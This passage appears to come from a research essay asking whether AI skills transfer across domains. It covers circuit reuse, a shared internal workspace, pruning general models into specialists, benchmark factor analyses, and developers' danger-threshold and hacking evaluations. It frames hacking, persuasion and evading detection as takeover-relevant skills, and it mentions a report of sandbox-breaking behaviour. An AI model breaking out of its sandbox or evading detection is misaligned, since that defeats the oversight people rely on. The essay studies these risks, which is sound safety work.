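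The researchers had to know the right answer to make this repair, so the model had not been one small adjustment away from solving the task by itself. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because pointing a suppressing head at the wrong answers will help. The more interesting result is that redirecting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. After the repairs, the mover heads gave less weight to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name task. The two groups of heads therefore work together in the same way in both tasks.

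Other pairs of tasks had much less in common. Only 3 of the 18 components that GPT2-Medium used to pick a plausible end date for an event also belonged to the name circuit. For recalling a country's capital, 4 of the 16 components did, and all four were mover heads, which copy out the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a related problem, that the overlap it found between two yes-or-no tasks might come from producing the answer and not from the reasoning that led to it.

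The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues' two main tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT2-Large, but none in GPT2-XL. Many of the heads still played similar roles, so the larger network seems to have had several copies of the same mechanism. If so, training that improves the copy used for one task might not change the copy used for the other.

### Addition, languages and fine-tuning

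In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, gets from a prompt to its answer. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and usually involve many neurons. They found that the model uses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. This makes sense because a text can require a sum without containing a plus sign, for example when it gives the year a war began and how long it lasted.

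Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses some of the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Lindsey and colleagues found both language-specific and language-independent circuits, and the language-independent ones were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. GPT-2 showed the opposite trend, but the two studies measured different things, and two tasks can share features without sharing the heads that process them.

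These studies examine finished networks, so they cannot show whether training on one task improved the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) comes closer by comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on mathematics substantially improves entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which thing is where as a text goes on. The original model and its fine-tuned versions use mainly the same circuit for this. The circuit tracks the position of the right entity, and the fine-tuned versions handle that positional information better.

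Training on mathematics therefore strengthened a part that another task needed, so the cause of the transfer is visible. Because the circuit already existed, this result agrees with Cheng and colleagues' view that further training can improve performance on a new task without creating a new way to solve it.

### A shared workspace

The strongest evidence for a common core comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a small set of internal patterns that many processes in a model can use. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in the network's activity would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They call these patterns the J-space.

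One experiment used prompts that asked for France's capital, main language and continent. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in the middle layers and changed nothing else. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent, so a single pattern had served as the input to three kinds of recall.

Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the method may have found the wrong patterns for them.

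Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each token of the text and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. In the strongest version of this test, the model could answer hardly any questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" It also became much worse at translation, summarising and writing sonnets. Its ability to judge whether a review was favourable and to answer multiple-choice questions was almost unaffected. The model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

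The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, so most processing happens outside it. When the model was given a Spanish passage and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss how closely the workspace in language models resembles the theory of human consciousness that inspired the work. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the basic result does not depend on Anthropic's models alone.

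A workspace makes it easier to combine skills, which was difficult for Ma and Narayanan's small network and the robot π0.7. But a model still needs separate knowledge to use the information a workspace shares. Swapping in "China" produces "Beijing" only because the model had already learned China's capital. Similarly, a workspace could make a conclusion about a target's software available when the model writes a deceptive email, but the model would still need to have learned how to write such an email.

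A better workspace might nevertheless improve many kinds of reasoning at once. The workspace has a small capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, it held only about six at a time. If that limit holds back planning, hacking and research alike, training that eased it for one of them could help the others, though nobody has yet shown this. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space. In that case, heavy training in one domain could build circuits that no other domain uses.

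### Heuristics and fractured representations

Some abilities that look unified are collections of small tricks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in the paper responds when the result lies between 4 and 6, and raises the scores of tokens such as "5" and "005". In an invented example, such neurons could add 47 and 36 without any component carrying out the addition method taught in school. One raises the scores of all numbers in the eighties and another raises the scores of all numbers ending in 3, so 83 gets the most support.

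This is consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' finding, because a bag of heuristics for sums can be useful wherever a sum comes up. But such heuristics are less likely than a general procedure to help with anything else. A model that had learned a general procedure for carrying digits might apply it to longer numbers or to a different number system, which a neuron for results between 4 and 6 cannot do.

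*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that such untidiness is normal, and criticises the belief that a network's internal organisation improves as the network grows. It suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which the network represents one idea in several redundant pieces. These pieces also become entangled with pieces of other ideas, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

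If this is right, fracturing would limit positive transfer, because improving one piece would leave the others unchanged, and entanglement would cause interference between unrelated tasks. KataGo's failures look like fracturing, since it learned to defend some ring-shaped groups of stones but not others. The idea was proposed as a hypothesis, though, and the features that Claude uses in three languages are evidence against an extreme version of it.

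### When a shared part helps

When two circuits have a part in common, training on one task helps with the other only if the shared part was limiting performance on that other task. Finding a shared part therefore does not show that training will transfer. Suppose the second task has two steps that must both succeed, and the shared part gets its step right 98% of the time while a separate part gets the other step right 40% of the time. If the two fail independently, the model succeeds 39% of the time, and perfecting the shared part raises this to only 40%. If the shared part is instead right 50% of the time and the separate part 90%, perfecting the shared part doubles the success rate from 45% to 90%.

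In GPT2-Medium, reuse brought little benefit. The model performed the name task perfectly and used most of the same heads for the colour task, yet it got about half the colours wrong. The shared heads could still function but did not receive the right information. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerned was not available early enough for the inhibition heads to use.

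Most of the circuits that researchers have traced perform simple tasks, such as copying a name, adding two numbers or recalling a capital. Leading models already do these things almost perfectly, so getting better at them would add little to their skill at hacking or persuasion. The abilities that separate a superhuman performer from an expert are more likely to be specific to the domain, such as knowing which kinds of flaw a particular type of software tends to have. Long chains of reasoning may be an exception, since many domains need them and models still make mistakes in them. We can't settle this from present studies, because nobody has traced a complete circuit for one superhuman skill in a language model and compared it with the circuit for another.

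### Skills that need others first

In some cases, a network cannot learn a second skill without a part it shares with the first. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task to show this. The network is given a string of ones and zeros and has to classify the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. The task has four simple versions, each using a different set of four positions, and a combined version that uses all 16.

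They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five versions, and 27 of them learned the combined version. Those 27 typically needed no more than 200 million examples, about 40 million of which were of the combined version. Another 40 networks were trained on the combined version alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

This is probably because a network can work out the answers for the four small groups in one layer and combine them in the next. Training on the simple versions teaches it the first step. Without that training, it has to learn a rule about 16 positions at once, and a partly correct rule gives almost no sign that it is getting closer.

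A specialist could not make up for the lack of this positive transfer even with fifty times as much training. If real skills depend on each other in this way, that would help explain why the best systems in so many fields are general. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero also mastered chess by playing nothing else, perhaps because its early games, against a weak copy of itself, were easy enough to learn from.

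Takeover-relevant skills probably build on ordinary ones. It is hard to exploit a flaw in a program without understanding programs, or to deceive people without some idea of what they believe. If a developer leaves intrusion exercises out of training, the model therefore misses only the last stage of learning to break into systems. It still learns the earlier stages from useful work, and it may need relatively little further training to learn the rest.

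### Cutting a general network down

A developer could instead train a general network and then delete the skills it should not have. This would be easy if each skill occupied its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this approach on small networks that had learned two separate families of the odd-or-even task. They ranked the neurons by their importance to the first family's combined task and removed the least important ones, hoping to keep that task and lose the other family's.

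The two tasks were often entangled. Even after the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without harming the wanted task, a little further training could often bring back some of the unwanted one. The amount varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some the unwanted task disappeared permanently. A developer would therefore have to check each network individually, by trying to retrain the deleted skill instead of just testing for it.

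The researchers had more success when they trained the network further on the wanted task before removing any neurons, with a penalty on each neuron's weights. This penalty pushes the network to use few neurons for the task and shrinks the other neurons' weights towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers could not recover the unwanted task, however many neurons they removed.

Language models are harder to divide. When Michaud and colleagues cut Llama-3.2-1B down to a model for Python code and then retrained it briefly, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that their fairly simple method could find. They did not test what else the smaller model could still do, so it is unclear how narrow it had become.

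Cutting down the general model took much less data than training a small Python model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. Starting from a generalist may therefore be the most data-efficient way to build a specialist, but the specialist may keep traces of skills that its developer meant to remove. That makes Drexler's world of bounded services harder to reach safely, because a service that seems unable to do anything else might regain a deleted skill after a little training.

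For Michaud and colleagues, this practical problem raises a basic question about what makes these models general. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over a similar question, though the paper does not mention their debate. If a model's generality comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the few that a specialist needs. If it comes from a single algorithm that does everything, a specialist as strong as a general model might have to contain that algorithm, which would also make it capable of much else. The J-space suggests something in between, with many specialised processes exchanging information through a small common workspace. A specialist that had to reason flexibly would then need the workspace but only some of the processes, and developers do not yet have a reliable way to separate them in a large model.

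## Do abilities rise together across models?

Developers test each new language model on dozens of benchmarks, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Anyone can study this pattern across hundreds or thousands of models using published scores, without training or inspecting a network. It is much harder to establish why the skills go together.

### Turning many scores into one

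Test scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The tests use different scales, so researchers first adjust each column to have an average of zero and the same spread.

With two tests, such as mathematics and programming, each model can be plotted as a point on a chart. If the points lie close to a sloping line, a model's position along that line is enough to estimate both scores. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out. A model's position on this line, called the first component, is a weighted sum of its scores. If most of the variation between models lies along the line, this one number can summarize a model's results on all the tests. The same calculation works for any number of tests. The second component is a model's position along another line, at right angles to the first, chosen to capture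 as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Suppose that every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The first component then captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of ten tests has the same correlation r across models, the first principal component explains 10% of the variance in standardized scores when r is 0, 55% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9. With only four tests, it explains at least 25%, even if the tests are uncorrelated.

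Factor analysis, a closely related method, assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores. It separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each one. Psychologists developed it to study people, after Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### The general factor in language models

Scores on different tests rise together more strongly in language models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 downloadable models, chosen from 3,862 by removing near-copies. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people. Part of this difference comes from the tests. None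 measured spatial ability, and some had more than a thousand questions, which reduces the effect of luck. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

Other studies have found similar patterns in quite different samples. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used only models that had no training beyond pretraining. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial and open models, so these two studies are not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from different periods. The main exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues,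 2023), which found three factors instead of one.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component, 79% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | First component, 92% |
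| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | First component, 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | First component, 64% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component, about half; a second on which Claude models stand apart |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and methods. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because its tests are more varied, including video, computer use and a factory-building game.

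Burnell and colleagues' three factors represent reasoning, comprehension and the basic ability to predict text. The factors were positively correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so this result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. The same scores can often be described either as several related abilities or as one general ability with smaller ones beneath it. With only 29 models, the three-factor description also fitted the data poorly.

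Zhu's tests are closer to the work that companies pay for. Four of the twelve measure professional tasks or the use of software tools over many steps, and they correlate with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. A simple average of the other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variation in these practical tests among models not used in the fitting. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. One number accounts for most of the differences between these models, but probably not all.

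Scores on different creative tasks also tend to rise together. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor captures 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. Because all six domains are creative, this result alone doesn't show whether creative models are also good at mathematics.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Old and new models are hard to compare because models rarely take all the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to compare them through the tests they share. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect the two. The method estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time of its analysis. On this index,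 GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, scored 167.

The method gives each model only one capability number, so the index cannot show how many abilities a model has. A better test is whether that number reproduces the model's separate scores, and Epoch AI reports that it does so very well. But *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that any single index reduces a varied profile to one number, and quotes Epoch AI's warning that a narrow model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. For a skill such as hacking, an index built only from cyber tests would be more informative.

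Epoch AI has also compared how different tests rank models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. (One sentence in its notes swaps these figures, apparently by mistake.) If skills in mathematics and programming developed independently, we might expect a much larger gap between the two figures. But both figures include models released years apart, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test, which raises both correlations.

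### How a shared trend creates correlation

Two skills can correlate strongly without either helping the other. Suppose that each model's score in mathematics is the sum of a trend, which rises with release date, and some independent variation. Its score in hacking is the sum of the same trend and different independent variation. If the trend has a variance of 9 across all the models, and the independent part of each score has a variance of 1, the correlation is:

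9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

The trend varies much less among models released in a single year. If its variance is 1, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Developers might have trained for mathematics and hacking separately, with better data for both each year. With ten such skills, the first component would capture 91% of the variation across all years and 55% within one year. Many published figures fall between these percentages, so a large general factor is not by itself evidence of transfer.

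This may also explain part of the decline that Krakauer found, from 92% to 64%. He attributes it to the arrival of models that reason at length, which were much better at some tests than others. But he compared models within short periods. When he added each new model to all the earlier ones, the first component still explained more than 90% of the variance. By late 2024, the best models were also near the top of several of his tests, leaving only small differences to analyse. Four models are also far too few to show that general ability was separating into distinct abilities, because they can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least 33% of the variance even if the scores were random.

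Researchers can test the trend explanation by calculating the expected score for each release date and analysing how far each model is above or below it. In the invented example, this would reduce the correlation to zero. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five tests, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Every pair of tests was still positively correlated. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the leading factor's share of the variation common to several tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true change could be zero or more than twice as large.

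A general factor therefore remains after adjusting for date, but this does not show that transfer caused it. Companies release small and large models in the same month, and the large ones are usually better at everything. The adjustment can also remove too much. If a real general ability improved steadily over time, subtracting the trend would remove much of it.

### Is the general factor just size?

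*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 downloadable models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as following logical arguments and tracking objects that change places. Adjusting for the number of parameters reduced the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a standard factor analysis, one general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When Kearns built parameter count into the model and rescaled the scores, two large factors replaced it, accounting for 41% and 36%. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

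His results do not fully support this. An analysis that rescaled the scores but left out size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size clearly matters, but it explained less than half the variation in that factor, and a correlation of 0.48 remained after adjusting for it.

Increasing a model's size and training compute could also improve many skills together without any of those skills helping the others. Ruan and colleagues compared models within the same family, which were trained in much the same way at different scales. In each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Release date is a less likely explanation, because developers often release the sizes of a family together. But the training data included mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, and a larger model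 learns more from all of them, so one larger training run can improve many skills separately.

### One ability or many purchases

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only make the whole model better or worse. In the other, there are many separate abilities, and developers do unrelated work to improve each one because customers want models that are good at many things. Yudkowsky's compact core resembles the first world, and Hanson's accumulation of content resembles the second.

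The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence that abilities rise together because developers improve many of them separately, rather than because one general ability underlies them all. Models score highly on this component if they are better at office work and computer use than their general level would predict, and worse at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps. If one general ability determined performance in every domain, that focus should have made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics too.

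Epoch AI acknowledges that this is weak evidence, since the second component was barely larger than chance would produce. The component's negative weights are also partly a product of the method, because the first component's weights are all positive and any second component at right angles to it must have some negative ones. The negative weights do not show that training on coding made Claude worse at mathematics. Claude's weakness in mathematics also did not last, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics, or general improvements may have closed the gap.

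A similar problem affects Krakauer's evidence for specialisation. After he removed the first component from five tests, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and seven were negative, which he interprets as a sign of separate groups of abilities. However, if the first component weights the five tests about equally, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and this forces the average correlation to be close to −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

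Developers pay for practice environments in particular industries, which would seem wasteful if training on mathematics improved bookkeeping just as much. This spending suggests that transfer is limited, but there are other possible explanations. A bookkeeping environment might teach the model the software and conventions that accountants use, while the reasoning it needs comes from other training. Developers may also buy many environments because variety itself improves general ability, as it seemed to when Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on 100 game tasks. Epoch AI gives no figures for how much each environment improves skills outside its own industry, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

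The best evidence for a broader ability is that results on simple tests can predict results on more complicated ones. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to predict how well models would act as agents, which take a series of actions to reach a goal. They fitted the relationship on models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. Programming skill was especially important to the prediction. The accuracy of the prediction is hard to explain if acting as an agent is an entirely separate skill, though agents could rely on programming skill even if all skills don't share a common core.

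As Krakauer recounts, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor in people's test scores could arise without a single general ability, because each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. Something similar could happen in language models, which reuse some attention heads across several tasks but not all. Training on mathematics would then transfer partly to hacking, improving the components that both use and leaving the rest of hacking unchanged.

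These explanations differ in what they imply about dangerous skills. If all skills depend on one underlying ability, a developer could hardly improve a model's mathematics without also improving its hacking and persuasion. If developers train each skill separately, a skill that nobody trained for would lag, but hacking and persuasion might not lag for long, since they overlap with software testing and sales. If one large training run improves many separate skills, the contents of the training data matter most.

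### A task that nobody trained for

Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task they have not practised. If scores on it rose with general capability, that would be evidence for one underlying ability. Outsiders cannot easily identify such a task because they do not know what leading models saw in training. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which creates a selection effect.

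Haznitrama and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one with tests that psychologists use to assess patients. In one, the model sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and has to work out from feedback when the rule changes. In another, it searches boxes for tokens without rechecking boxes it knows are empty. In the third, it completes a pattern of symbols or shapes. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

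Scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ordinary average, although it is the closest of these tests to a classic measure of human intelligence. The models were generally much worse with images than with text, so the low correlation may reflect their vision more than their reasoning. Still, the results show that scores on one unusual task can follow general capability closely while scores on another hardly follow it. The tests are unusual only as benchmarks for language models. Descriptions of them have been in print for decades, and developers may have trained models on similar puzzles.

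Chess is another partial test, because few customers buy a general model to play it. General models have improved at it quickly, which suggests that they benefit somewhat from general progress, although the ones Bhaskar and colleagues tested were still below master level.

### How far ARC-AGI-3 serves

The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to measure how well an AI system learns something new. The system plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. These models were already very good at mathematics and programming, so any general ability behind their scores on other tests was not enough to do well at these games.

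Scores then rose fast. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the program that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long game. Both results came out on the same day and used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with other models.

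The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that general progress carries over to unfamiliar tasks only if no developer prepared for these games. Developers had a reason to prepare, since ARC-AGI-3 was a prominent public challenge and OpenAI advertised Astra's result when it released the model. They could build similar games and train on them. Because the test games are secret, a model can't memorise their solutions, but it can still practise exploring small grid worlds and guessing their rules. We can't tell how much of Astra's score came from such practice without knowing what it trained on.

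The low score in March is also limited evidence, because when every model scores close to zero, the scores vary too little to show whether better general models are better at the task. Small improvements in several skills might barely change a model's score until the model can finish a game, and then raise it quickly.

A more convincing test of whether abilities rise together would use tasks that researchers kept secret until developers had finished training their models. The researchers would commit to reporting every task, including those the models solved easily, and would compare models released at about the same time. This would remove much of the effect of targeted training and release date. A strong correlation with general capability could still arise because larger training runs taught many skills at once, so the test could not replace an experiment that changed the training for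 one skill and measured the others.

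## Evaluations of takeover-relevant skills, one by one

AI developers test new models for a few takeover-relevant skills and announce when a model crosses a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. These tests and announcements provide a partial record of when particular dangerous skills reached a high level, which correlations between benchmarks cannot show.

### Thresholds and their dates

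OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

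Sometimes a company's tests show that a model meets the definition. At other times the company cannot rule this out and applies the safeguards as a precaution.

| Date | Model | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Measured |
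| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met | Measured, with some uncertainty |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 still not met | Measured |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's expected future models | AI research threshold met | Forecast |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Measured |

The precautionary rows are weak evidence of when models gained a skill. In August 2025, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The row for Mythos 5.1 records when a judgement was made, and earlier models may already have had the same ability.

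Anthropic and OpenAI each first declared an AI research threshold met in November 2026, within about a week of each other. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing with the US financial regulator in which Anthropic bases its decision on expected models and the overall rate of progress instead of on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. OpenAI's declaration concerns an available model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that it is the first model the company has released at its High level for helping to improve AI systems.

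Persuasion and strategic planning do not appear in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the capabilities OpenAI tracks. A model could become superhuman at persuasion without crossing the threshold for any of these.

### How good models are at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of hacking test. In its short tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. In a "cyber range", it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

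Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level short tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published a year later. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second cyber range, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

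AISI also estimates the length, in human expert time, of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI cannot say by how much because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. For software engineering, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research organisation. Hacking and ordinary programming have therefore improved at similar rates, which is consistent with either transfer between the two skills or training on both.

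AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that were not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. However, a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so the results are weak evidence about whether they could break in from outside.

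On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore tested it on newer ones, and experts confirmed that it could turn unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks.

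Outside testers at the security company Irregular found clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the hardest level, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened".

Irregular also found uneven progress within hacking. Between Sol and Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% at simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Average success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, although that skill had the most room to improve. An AI attempting a takeover would probably need to evade detection as well as break in.

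### The dispute over Mythos Preview's training

Anthropic describes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview as a by-product of general progress, and Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

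The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic trained the model to find and repair bugs, which is an ordinary part of software work, or included security puzzles in a large collection of programming exercises. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws and at exploiting them.

A rival explanation, proposed outside the company without inside information, is that Anthropic used RL directly on security tasks. Hacking suits RL well because attacks are easy to check and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. The gains also look like the result of targeted training, since Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas.

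But general progress could also produce a sudden jump in hacking, because an exploit works only if each of its many steps goes right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts. If general progress raises its reliability at each step by half, to 90%, it will succeed in about 35% of attempts, almost 60 times as often.

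Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an index of about fifteen cyber tests to estimate how unusual the jump was. The index is built with a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These figures compare cyber scores only with earlier cyber scores. If Mythos Preview was just as far ahead in general ability, that would be enough to explain its lead in hacking.

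Most tests in the index measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI considers it clear that models have improved at this. It is less sure that they have improved at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the organisations may have found more because they looked harder. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

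Differences between newer models at finding flaws also look fairly small. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%.

This split fits both explanations. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so general progress had less room to improve that skill, and direct training on attacks would have improved exploitation most.

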